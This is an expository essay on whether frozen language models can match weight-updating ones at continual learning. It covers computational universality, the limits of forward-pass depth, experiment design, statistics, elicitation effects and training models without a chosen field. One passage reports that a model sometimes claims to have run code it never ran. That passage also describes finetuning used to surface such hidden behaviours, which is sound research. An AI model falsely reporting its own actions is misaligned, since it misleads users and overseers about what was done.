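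A language model on its own is not computationally universal, because it reads a limited number of tokens and so has only finitely many possible inputs. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory of named values without changing the model's weights. In each cycle, the software fetched a prompt from memory, gave it to the model and saved any values in the reply. The prompts described a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The machine's next move depends only on its current state and symbol, so Schuurmans had only 29 cases to check, and the model answered all of them correctly. The surrounding software only matched and replaced simple text patterns, so it could not have done general computation by itself.

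The success took a lot of work. Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle, and some other models failed. He could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions, so he wrote the whole program without them.

Almost two years later, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) did without the separate memory. The model instead reads a short stretch from the front of a long string of symbols and adds its output to the end. Given a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system without help. Chatbots do not normally produce text this way, and something outside the model still has to store the part of the string the model isn't reading.

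Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, designed one transformer of fixed size and proved that, for every function a computer can calculate, there is a prompt that makes this transformer calculate it for inputs of any length. The prompt contains a program in a simple language, and the transformer executes the program by writing out each step. If a Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs at most a constant times t log t tokens. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens.

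Any learning algorithm that runs on a computer is a program, so these results cover it. A frozen model with enough memory could carry out every weight update of a deep Q-network, record the changing weights in its notes, and then use them to play. So a frozen system can in principle learn beyond a teacher. Byrnes accepts this but regards it as a trivial sense in which a language model can do anything, because the model could emulate a machine without understanding what the machine is doing.

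The number of tokens this would take shows why Byrnes is unimpressed. A small network with a million weights needs roughly six million arithmetic operations to train on one example. If a language model used ten tokens to write out each operation, a million training steps would take 60 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 years at a thousand tokens a second. A graphics chip could do the same arithmetic in seconds. Letting the model run code that trains a second network avoids most of those tokens, but Byrnes wouldn't count that as the model's own learning.

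The theorems also don't show that the model would ever write a suitable prompt, only that one exists. Schuurmans designed his prompts by hand, and Qiu and colleagues designed both the prompts and the transformer's weights. In a test of the separation claim, the frozen system receives only its experience and has to find a suitable learning procedure for itself. Its developer would have to train it to do that well.

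*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) considers transformers whose numbers have a fixed precision, as they do on real hardware. When inputs can be any length, rounding errors prevent such a transformer from reproducing some Turing machines, including one that does arithmetic. This is consistent with the result of Qiu and colleagues, who let the precision grow with the length of the calculation. An agent that combines fixed-precision transformers with a memory can compute anything a Turing machine can.

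The paper's result on training is less encouraging for frozen models. Random training has zero probability of producing a transformer with the required power if the model can write only a limited chain of thought, the text it generates while working on an answer. It is unclear how far this applies to real training, because developers choose their data and methods carefully. *Position* (2026), a paper on how context handling affects what transformers can compute, recommends that researchers supplement universality proofs with explicit resource budgets and criteria for what a system can learn.

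### Unfamiliar concepts and the depth of a forward pass

The most detailed argument for weight updates concerns the number of steps a model can take in sequence. In a forward pass, each layer works on all the tokens at once, and results only move upwards. What layer 7 computes for the 12th token can affect layer 8 for the 72nd token, but it can't affect layer 4. In one pass, an 80-layer model therefore performs at most 80 layers of work in sequence, even if its context holds a million tokens. This limit affects even simple problems. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that transformers without a chain of thought can't compute parity, which means deciding whether a string of any length contains an odd number of ones.

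Generated text lifts this limit. When the model picks a token and adds it to the context, the first layer can use a result from the last, so T tokens allow up to 80T layers of work in sequence. But a token carries only about 17 bits, while a list of 8,192 two-byte numbers inside the model holds about 131,000. The KV cache saves the keys and values from every layer, but those from a high layer are available only to the same layer in later passes, so the early layers get the results of this work only through the generated tokens.

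Byrnes set out his argument in the discussion under his essay, using linear algebra as the example. To understand eigenvectors, someone must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, what a matrix is. If a model's training contained none of these ideas, it would have to work them out from the text in its context, each in later layers than the one it depends on. If there are too many ideas for the number of layers, the forward pass ends before the model can interpret the sentence it needs, and the token it produces probably won't help. The next pass uses the same weights, so it runs into the same difficulty.

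He doesn't think notes would help. The model's weights haven't changed, so its notes are just more text about concepts the weights don't contain, and the model can't understand them any better than the textbook. A human student who spends weeks on the same book can read her own notes because her brain has changed. If she could send them back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks to understand them.

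Some of these steps are better established than others. In the standard design, results move upward through the layers, and this limits how much sequential work the model can do in a single pass. But Byrnes has no proof that understanding eigenvectors takes more layers than a large model has. Nobody knows how many layers an unfamiliar concept requires, or whether several concepts can share the same layers. It's also a conjecture that the model would find its own notes as hard to understand as the textbook.

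A commenter called Alex challenged the conjecture about notes. He argued that changing the KV cache is not very different in principle from changing the weights, as far as the next forward pass is concerned. If the model used a long chain of thought to work out what a matrix is and then wrote a short description of it, the early layers could process the description quickly and store a rich representation of the concept in the cache, perhaps at the full stop. Later passes could retrieve that representation, leaving most of their layers free for the next concept.

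The theorem from Dherin and colleagues supports the comparison, because the effect of the cached text on any one token equals the effect of some change in the weights. The theorem doesn't show that the early layers could form a good representation of a new concept. Alex thought current models were bad at forming one and wasn't sure that training on ordinary text would make them better. He expected that reinforcement learning could teach this skill, though inefficiently.

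Byrnes replied that a textbook probably already contains a short description of a matrix. He argued that the book and the chain of thought together are just a longer book, and he doesn't believe any book could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. Alex answered that a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, using analogies to things it already knew. It could make several attempts and notice which ones it later failed to understand.

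Alex has a reasonable point, because textbook authors write for people and have never tried to suit the early layers of a transformer. But rewriting has limits. If every concept is defined by two earlier ones, 20 rounds of replacing each term with its definition produce about a million terms. The model would need to find short descriptions that avoid this expansion, which may be a large part of understanding a subject.

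Schuurmans's experiment reveals a different weakness in Byrnes's argument. Each of the model's replies applied one of 29 small rules without requiring any grasp of the whole program, yet the complete system could carry out any computation. A model can therefore make progress over many passes on something it couldn't understand in one. Byrnes could answer that following rules blindly is a hopeless way to learn a science, and he may well be right. That answer is about practicality, though, so his argument is a reason to expect frozen transformers to learn slowly or badly, not proof that they can't learn. An experiment with a subject missing from the training data would test his argument more directly.

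Another commenter asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's output for the previous token. Results would then no longer have to pass through a single token to get back to the early layers. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network, which carries a large set of numbers forward from each step to the next, could in principle use a billion of them to imitate the billion weights of some other learner. The frozen weights would contain a rule for learning, and what the network learned would be stored in the changing numbers. He doubts that training would ever produce such a network, and expects that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original learner. These claims about training and efficiency are also conjectures.

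### Tracking a world that is too big to learn

In 2007, Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued that a learner too small to represent its whole world can do better by tracking, or constantly adjusting to its present situation, than by keeping the one fixed solution that works best overall. Sutton's company builds agents that learn continuously.

Suppose the pressure at the water plant stays one unit above normal for 100 days, then one unit below for 100 days, and keeps alternating for a reason the learner can't observe. The learner stores a single number w, its prediction of the pressure relative to normal. If w settles on the long-run average, it is 0 and the squared error is 1 every day. If w instead moves halfway towards each new reading y, using w ← w + 0.5(y − w), the squared error is about 4 on the day of a change, 1 the next day, 0.25 the day after, and so on. These errors total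 about 5.3 every 100 days, an average of 0.053 per day.

The pressure in this example repeats the same 200-day cycle forever, so a larger learner could memorise the cycle and make no errors. Tracking is better only because this learner is too small to do that. If Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is right, no learner is large enough to do it for the whole world.

But w could be a line in a file instead of a weight. A frozen model could take the latest reading from its context and predict the same value for the next day. That model would make an error of 4 once every 100 days, an average of 0.04 per day, which is slightly better than the learner that moves halfway. So the changing memory that a small learner needs can be its context.

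Whether attention uses that memory well is less certain. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, a paper presented at ICML, analysed a frozen attention layer that reads a series of regression tasks in one prompt. Each task t has its own hidden rule w_t and provides M examples. They used linear attention, and each token could draw only on earlier ones. With many examples, long training prompts and inputs that vary equally in every direction, the error caused by the other tasks is

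‖(1/t) Σ w_s − w_t‖²,

where the sum runs over all the tasks up to t. The layer predicts from the average of every rule it has seen so far.

For rules that alternate between +1 and −1, the average after four tasks is 0 and the error is 1, the same as for the learner that settled. More examples per task reduce the noise but can't remove this error, because they strengthen the influence of the old tasks as much as that of the current one. The layer can also forget. When Li and colleagues returned to an earlier task at the end of the prompt, the intervening tasks had altered the prediction, although all the original examples were still in the context. They attribute the forgetting to a change in how much each task counts, with no loss of information.

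They found similar effects in more realistic models. In a 12-layer network of the GPT-2 type, adding a few examples per task increased the error on later tasks, and the error fell again only with more examples. They also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, examples of classifying the sentiment of a text, followed by examples of sorting news by topic. With one example of each, the earlier sentiment example reduced accuracy on the news from 73.6% to 58.0%. With 19 of each, there was no such loss. Accuracy on sentiment fell much more after the news examples, from 93.4% to 47.2% with one example of each and from 92.2% to 53.6% with 19. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%.

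The drop in sentiment accuracy is a serious failure for a model that still has all the examples in its context. But the experiment didn't include a model that updates its weights, and a network trained on sentiment and then on news can also forget. Larger models may separate the tasks better. Li and colleagues present their results as fundamental limits of attention, but their proof of averaging is for linear attention.

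Ordinary softmax attention can give more weight to recent examples. Each example's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so if the scores rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, from each example to the next, every example gets twice the weight of the one before it. The latest reading then counts for about a half, the previous one for a quarter and the one before that for an eighth. Moving halfway towards each new reading produces the same weights. A frozen attention layer can therefore track the readings as the online learner in the example does, as long as it has been trained to score recent readings this way.

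This works for the pressure because the model already has a way to represent it. An online learner can also change its representation, such as by learning to detect a vibration that it used to treat as noise. A frozen model could do something similar if its existing features already captured the vibration and only had to be combined in a new way. Otherwise, it would have to build the missing feature from text in its context, and neither the tracking argument nor the regression theorems establish how well a large language model can do that.

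## Building a fair comparison between updating and frozen systems

Theory doesn't settle whether a practical frozen model can keep up with one that updates its weights, so researchers have to compare the two experimentally. They first choose a task on which experience should help. Then they give the same experience to several copies of one model, each of which stores it in a different way, and compare their scores with that of a copy that remembers nothing. The copies need comparable amounts of computing, memory and tuning. If the copy that updates its weights does best, the researchers still have to check whether it learned something new and whether its lead grows.

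### A task that rewards experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a task that measures learning during use. First, there must be room to improve, and better general training alone must not be able to close the gap. Second, the problems in the sequence must share hidden structure that a system can discover, such as the odd naming conventions of one company's database. Third, the system must get feedback, such as an error message or the true outcome of something it predicted.

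Predicting seal failures at the water plant could be a suitable task. Suppose each type of seal gives its own undocumented warning before it fails, and the assistant is told after every prediction whether it was right. In a simulated plant, the researcher can choose these warnings at random, so no model can have read about them during training.

In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa said that people most often asked him why he didn't just chain existing exam questions together. His example was AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its problems share no structure, so solving the first is little help with the second. Even a perfect learner would score about the same on such a chain as a system that forgot everything between questions, so comparing updating and frozen systems this way would not show whether online learning helps. A stronger base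 model would still score higher, which someone who looked only at the total might mistake for better learning.

The task also has to test the ability that the claim is about. For example, fewer wasted database queries would be evidence about learning a workplace, but very little evidence about whether a frozen model can master an unfamiliar science.

### The arms of the experiment

The arms of an experiment, meaning the versions of the system being compared, should all start from the same weights and receive the same stream of experience. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent by its current context h_t, its written memory m_t and a change Δ_t to its starting weights θ_0, so that it acts with the weights θ_0 + Δ_t. If Δ_t stays at zero, the agent is frozen. A researcher can therefore run every arm with one program and switch each of these three parts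 on or off, which avoids accidental differences in tools or instructions.

| Arm | What the system keeps between tasks | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | Nothing | The ability the base model starts with |
| Raw experience | The full record, in its context | Against no experience: whether the record helps a frozen model |
| Notes or retrieval | Files that it writes and reads back | Against raw experience: what is gained or lost by selecting and summarising |
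| Weight updates | Changed weights, with the context cleared | Against the better frozen arm: whether updating adds anything |
| Both | Changed weights and notes | Against each store alone: whether the other one adds to it |
| Irrelevant updates | Weights changed by the same method on unrelated data | Against relevant updates: whether the content of the experience matters |
| Periodic retraining | Weights that the developer retrains offline at intervals | Against continuous updates: whether learning has to happen during use |

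The updating system must start each task with an empty context. Otherwise it could read the answer from earlier text, and its score would not show what its weights had stored.

The irrelevant updates need the same number of training steps as the real ones. At the water plant, the researcher could train one copy on ordinary prose and another on the real pressure curves with their outcomes shuffled. From the shuffled data, the model can learn what a curve looks like and how to phrase a prediction, but not which curves precede a failure. If training on shuffled outcomes helps as much as training on true ones, the improvement did not come from learning the warning signs.

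The arm with both stores can behave differently from an arm with only one. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared context and weight updates under the same protocol. Agents that kept their past experience repeated less exploration, but they also tended to skip checks that the current task needed. When weight updates were added using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, agents still avoided the repeated exploration and also inspected and verified more. Another update method, SDPO, did not consistently produce both effects, so the failure of one method would be weak evidence against updating in general.

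A researcher has two reasonable ways to keep the experience equal. The first is to record one stream of tasks, actions and outcomes and give it to every arm, which isolates how well each one learns from given material. But an agent that learns to act differently would normally see different things, and a recording removes that advantage. The second is to let each arm make its own attempts at the same sequence of tasks. This is closer to real use, but a difference in scores could come from better exploration, better storage or both. Running both designs would help separate these two causes.

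### Measuring the gain

Let r_t^stateful be the reward on task t when the system has kept its earlier experience, and r_t^stateless the reward on the same task after a complete reset. Asawa and colleagues define the gain on that task as

g_t = r_t^stateful − r_t^stateless.

An easy task raises both terms, so its easiness cancels out. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the system had left to improve:

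normalised gain = (r̄^stateful − r̄^stateless) / (r_max − r̄^stateless),

where the bars are averages and r_max is the highest possible average reward.

In an invented example from the water plant, the assistant judges 40% of seals correctly with no experience. A frozen assistant with notes gets 58% right and an updating one gets 64%, gains of 18 and 24 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 60 points, and dividing by that gives normalised gains of 0.30 and 0.40.

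Both assistants have the same starting score, so the difference between their gains equals the difference between their final scores, 0.06. Gain is more useful for checking whether a system learned at all and for comparing different base models. A stronger model that went from 0.80 to 0.88 would have a gain of only 0.08, but its normalised gain would be 0.40, the same as the updating assistant's. Normalised gain becomes erratic near the maximum score. For a model that starts at 0.95, one more success in every 100 tasks adds 0.20 to its normalised gain.

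A high gain doesn't necessarily mean a system is good. Asawa acknowledged in Snorkel AI's transcript that a weak system could score well on gain because it starts badly, and he recommended looking at reward, gain and cost together.

The difference of 0.06 could easily be luck. If each arm had 200 independent tasks that it either passed or failed, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.64 × 0.36/200 + 0.58 × 0.42/200) ≈ 0.049.

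The updating assistant's lead is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they take a difference seriously, so this result is too weak to conclude that the updating assistant is better. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, each arm would need about 1,000 tasks.

Giving both assistants identical tasks can reduce that number. Suppose that among the same 200 tasks, the updating assistant passes 20 that the frozen one fails, and the frozen one passes eight that the updating one fails. The lead is still 12 tasks, or 0.06, but its standard error is now 0.026, so the lead is about 2.3 standard errors. The standard error shrinks this much only if the two assistants mostly pass and fail the same tasks.

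Even that calculation treats the tasks as independent, which is doubtful when a system is learning. An assistant that happens to discover an important warning sign on task 5 may do better on the next 195. It is safer to repeat the whole stream several times and treat each run as one observation. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times, shuffling the order of the problems where the task allowed it, and the 95% interval for one system's normalised gain still extended nine percentage points in each direction.

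### Matching memory, computing and effort

The KV cache is often the largest part of a frozen system's memory. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can read about a million tokens. Only ten of its 40 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 30 keep a state of fixed size. Each of the ten stores two keys and two values per token, each a list of 256 two-byte numbers. The cache therefore grows by 10 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 20,480 bytes per token, or about 20 gigabytes for a million tokens. The model's 35 billion weights take up 70 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a full context needs less than a third as much memory as the weights.

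The model's design can reverse this. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-32B has about as many weights, but all 64 of its layers store eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers, for a total of 262,144 bytes. If someone extended its context to a million tokens, the cache would need about 262 gigabytes, four times as much as the weights.

A fair comparison also depends on what each system stores for each user. A frozen model's notes may be a few megabytes of text, from which it can rebuild the cache when necessary. An updating system needs 70 gigabytes per user, or far less with an adapter, as long as the adapter is big enough for what it has to learn. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves a minimum size for any fixed store, such as an adapter, that replaces a context. To reproduce the answers a model gives with the context, the store must hold at least nearly as many bits of information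 about the context's material as those answers carry. An adapter of 262,144 two-byte numbers can't hold more than about four million bits however the developer trains it, and in practice it will hold fewer.

Updating and frozen systems use compute at different times. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only about three billion of its weights for each token. As a rough rule, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per weight used, so about six billion per token. Training takes about three times as many, or 18 billion per token. Ten rounds of training on a million tokens, in short passages, would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

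Reading takes more computation than this rule suggests, because the ten attention layers also compare each token with all the earlier ones. With a million tokens already in the context, that adds about 164 billion operations per new token. Reading the million tokens from the start takes about 0.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, half as many as the ten rounds of training. A frozen system that rereads everything before each task will have used more computation than the trained one by the third task. If it keeps the cache in memory, it only needs the additional 164 billion operations for each token of its answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, its total would match the trained system's after about 560 answers.

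These estimates cover training on a fixed text. Reinforcement learning also requires generating attempts to learn from, often several for each problem, and an online learner may repeat its training every day. A frozen model may use less compute for 50 questions about a set of records, while training would use less for a million. Researchers should therefore report how scores change with compute for several numbers of tasks.

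A frozen system can do better when it uses less than its full allowance. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared four configurations of the same agent on simulated retail tasks. When the agent kept its whole library of skills in the context, it succeeded on 65.6% of tasks and used about 147,000 tokens per success. When it managed its memory more selectively, it succeeded on 83.6% and used about 101,000. Comparing an updating model only with the agent that kept everything would have overstated the benefit of updating.

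Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each arm. Trying 40 learning rates for the updating system but only one set of instructions for the frozen system could favor the updating system. Each arm should get the same number of trial runs on a separate stream of tasks, and the researcher should then fix its settings before starting the real comparison.

### Elicitation mistaken for learning

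Even with equal budgets, training can raise a score just by getting the model to use an ability it already has but seldom uses. Researchers call this elicitation. If a sentence in the prompt could have had the same effect, the result is not evidence that the model's weights needed to change.

The best-known warning is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. This method samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4%. Giving each answer a random reward of one or zero still raised accuracy by 21.4 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1.

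Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must have been using something it already had. Shao and colleagues found that it often wrote out its reasoning as Python code, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

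These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the change in style could explain. With 65% of answers in code, the expected accuracy is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the starting score. If every answer had used code and the two accuracies had stayed the same, the model would have reached 60.9%, a rise of 11.5 points. So using more code explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the code itself also got better.

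Researchers disagree about the rest. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change the probability of a token, which they say favours whatever the model was already likely to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the rest to contamination, meaning that test problems had been in the training data. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research. Other researchers think random rewards do less damage to stronger models. The review considers the question open, but all three explanations involve what the model had before training.

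Tests on other models and newer questions would have revealed the problem. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the alternatives changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. If this kind of elicitation occurred in the experiment with seven arms, irrelevant updates or shuffled outcomes would improve performance nearly as much as real experience.

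### Weak instructions for the frozen model

A poor prompt can make a frozen model look unable to do something it could do with a better one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (Shao et al.) reports that a prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the developer's default prompt, without any change to the model's weights. That is almost as much as the model gained from training with random rewards. Asking the model to solve the problem using Python raised the score by 15.0 points.

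Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that in most of them the reported scores of the untrained models were well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested. They attribute such gaps to things like answer formats, sampling settings and limits on output length, all of which researchers can fix without training.

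Poor notes have a similar effect. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, removed entries one at a time from the notes written by four existing memory systems and measured how later scores changed. Between about 12% and 33% of the entries made later performance worse. Some were outdated, and others relied on information the agent would not have when it needed them. A frozen arm that uses such notes may lose because of its note-taking method, so an updating system should have to beat frozen arms that use several methods, including a plain record of past experience.

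The researcher should check whether the updating system's lead shrinks as they improve the frozen system's prompt or clean up its notes. They should develop the better prompt on separate tasks so that it doesn't give away the answers. If a person worked out the warning signs of the seals and the prompt explains them, that person has done part of the learning.

### Telling new knowledge from old

Two models with the same starting score may not be equally close to an ability. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo saved at different stages of its development. Two of these versions each initially solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

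Mao and colleagues propose random rewards as a test for such hidden differences. A model that improves under random rewards must be improving for some reason other than feedback about the right answers. They also trained two versions of the model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On one set of answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one 13.7. Because the training material was identical, the difference had to come from the starting weights.

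The results varied widely between runs. On another set of answers, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. If a researcher reports only the best run of an updating system, chance alone can look like a powerful learning method.

A more formal approach measures how much information a model absorbs from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

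EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n L_test(θ*).

Here θ_{i−1} are the weights before example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the losses use logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose two models train on 100 examples and both finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per example. The first model's loss is 3 bits on the first example, 1 bit on the second, and 0.1 bits on each one after that. Its total is 13.8 bits, an excess of 3.8 over the 10 bits it would have if its loss had been 0.1 throughout. This model probably only had to identify the task. The second model's loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1, for a total of 55 bits and an excess of 45, so it learned much more from the data. A model trained on random yes-or-no labels would have a loss of about 1 bit both before and after training, so its excess would be near zero.

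*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits, in many cases from a single example, can bring out much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a similar idea to find out what a model is already inclined to do. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After training on examples of this with 5% of an adapter's parameters, the model reached 64% of its score with the whole adapter. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model, it reached 0%. Training the whole adapter made the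 difference disappear. The experiment tested behaviours the model was capable of, so the method may work less well for abilities.

None of these measures sharply separates old knowledge from new. The fact that pump 7 shuts off at 40 bar takes only a few bits to learn, but elicitation could not have produced it. Donoway and colleagues also point out that learning the expected format causes a burst of early improvement that is separate from gaining an ability. A small number of bits therefore suggests existing ability most strongly when the task should require a lot of new information. A task with randomly chosen rules avoids much of this difficulty, because the base model can't already know them.

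### How a real advantage can stay hidden

A single experiment that finds no difference doesn't show that weight updates add nothing, because the updating method may be bad. Its learning rate may be too high, its adapter too small, or its training examples too narrow. If the updated model can't answer questions about the cases it trained on, its weights never stored the experience in a usable form. If it remembers those cases but has become worse at ordinary tasks, the updates may have caused forgetting. If the retrained arm succeeds by training offline on the same experience and online updating fails, the weights can store what was learned and the problem is the online method.

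Contamination can also hide the advantage of updating. If the base model has already learned the task from its training data, it starts near the maximum score and neither arm has much left to learn. The warning signs are a high score with no experience, a sharp drop when the researcher replaces names and numbers with new ones, and an ability to complete test questions from their opening words. The dispute over *Spurious Rewards* shows that contamination can instead exaggerate the advantage, if updates bring out memorised answers.

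Short tests favour the frozen system because all its experience fits in the context. *When Thoughts Become Memory* compares L_A(N), the average loss of a model whose context holds N units of experience, with L_B(n), the loss of a model trained on n units. Training is better exactly when L_B(n) < L_A(N). Even if the model learns less from each unit in training, training can eventually be better because n can keep growing after the context is full.

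Suppose a frozen model's context has room for 500 tasks, and with all of them in view the model gets 30% of new tasks wrong. An updating model gets 35% wrong after 500 tasks and 25% wrong after 2,000. A researcher who stopped at task 500 would conclude that the frozen model was better. A test is too short if the updating system's score is still rising when the test ends. Asawa and colleagues mostly used sequences of only tens of problems, and did not test any system that updates its weights. AI Engineer's *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a write-up of one of Asawa's talks, acknowledges that sequences of this length may not expose the limits of in-context learning.

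### A constant lead and a growing one

The average gain doesn't show how the gain changed over time. In the invented experiment, the updating assistant led by an average of 0.06 over 200 tasks. That lead could have been 0.06 in every block of 50 tasks, or it could have grown across the four blocks, from 0 to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

A constant lead over the frozen system suggests that the updates helped only early on, perhaps by teaching the model the format of the task or bringing out an ability it already had. That may be useful in a product. But Patel's editor gets better month after month, and Byrnes's sealed population builds each discovery on earlier ones, so their claims predict that the lead will grow with experience.

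Detecting a change in the lead takes much more data than detecting the lead itself. With 50 independent tasks per arm in each block, the rise from 0 to 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.14. Six independent runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.056, so the rise would be a little over two standard errors. If both systems approach the maximum score, the lead will shrink even if the updating system continues to learn faster, and only harder tasks can reveal the difference.

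If the updating system's lead grows during a run, the frozen system may have run out of room. The researcher can test this by doubling the frozen system's context or its space for notes and repeating the run. If the frozen system now falls behind after twice as many tasks, the advantage of updating is probably extra storage, and longer contexts could remove it. If it falls behind at the same point as before, more room doesn't help. That result would fit Byrnes's idea that the model can't use new concepts until they are in its weights, although poor note-taking could also explain it.

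Another check is to freeze a copy of the updating system halfway through. The copy then takes notes on everything that follows, while the original keeps updating its weights. If both improve equally in the second half, the early updates may have been necessary but the later ones were not. If the original keeps improving and the copy stalls, then for this model and this way of taking notes, the later updates add something the notes don't.

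## Learning a field that was absent from training

Byrnes's example of the unfamiliar textbook is hard to test on existing language models, because their training data covers nearly every science that has textbooks. A tester would have to train a new model on data that omits one subject, then give it a book on that subject.

### Two subjects to leave out

Byrnes suggests omitting from the training data all of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (tables of numbers). A developer could train the model only on text from before the subject existed, or on modern text stripped of everything that concerns linear algebra or builds on it. The developer would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it tricky questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, but he says nobody has run the experiment.

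He also uses linear algebra as the example in his argument about the limited depth of a forward pass, because the subject's concepts build on one another. He quotes a textbook's statement that when a row operation turns a matrix M into M′, multiplying by an elementary matrix E gives M′ = EM. This means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what matrices and row operations are. He expects the model to fail just as badly if its context also includes the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed parts of the subject in the 19th century.

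In another online discussion, a commenter proposed testing a model on angular momentum, the quantity that stays constant when a spinning skater pulls in her arms and speeds up. The training data would cover momentum and rotation but not angular momentum. The model would get some examples and time to think, and then answer questions. The commenter contrasted this new concept with a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave", which a model can probably learn from a list of examples because it already knows both parts.

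Byrnes offers some indirect evidence for his prediction. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. People doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts, and models fail more often in unusual private code with many interlocking parts. This evidence fits his view but has other explanations. For example, private code is often badly documented, and training may be a cheaper way to teach something that a model could learn from its context.

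Alex, the commenter who defended learning from notes, agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thinks larger ones might pass, so a failure by one current model would not settle his disagreement with Byrnes. They would learn more by testing frozen models of several sizes to see whether the larger ones do better.

### Removing the subject

The simplest way to keep a field out of training is to use only text from before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It was the largest such "vintage" model they knew of. At six operations per weight per token, training it took about 2 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost around $35,000 at an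 assumed $2.50 an hour. A university could easily afford the computing at this size, although the commenter who proposed angular momentum guessed that the test would be very expensive.

Filtering training text by date can't produce a model as capable as the best current ones, because there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train something like the original ChatGPT. Testing on linear algebra would leave even less text, because the cutoff would have to fall before Cayley's work on matrices in the mid-19th century.

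Filtering modern text by topic avoids that limit, but the researcher then has to decide which text belongs to the topic. Linear algebra, for example, is used in statistics, quantum mechanics, computer graphics and machine learning. A model trained without text from these fields may be worse at mathematics in general, regardless of how well it can learn from a book. The researcher could estimate this effect by training another model with an equal amount of other technical text removed.

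Training data filtered to exclude angular momentum could still contain the concept under another name. Kepler's second law states that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If the planet has mass m and angular momentum L, the line sweeps out an area of L/2m each second, so Kepler's law implies that L is constant. A model trained on texts about Kepler has therefore been exposed to an important part of the idea, but removing those texts would also remove a good deal of astronomy.

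### Checking for leaks

Filtering documents by date still lets some later facts into the training data. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronistic phrases in each document, yet Talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. It had also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated files or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Modern AI systems that the researchers tried for transcribing scanned pages also sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

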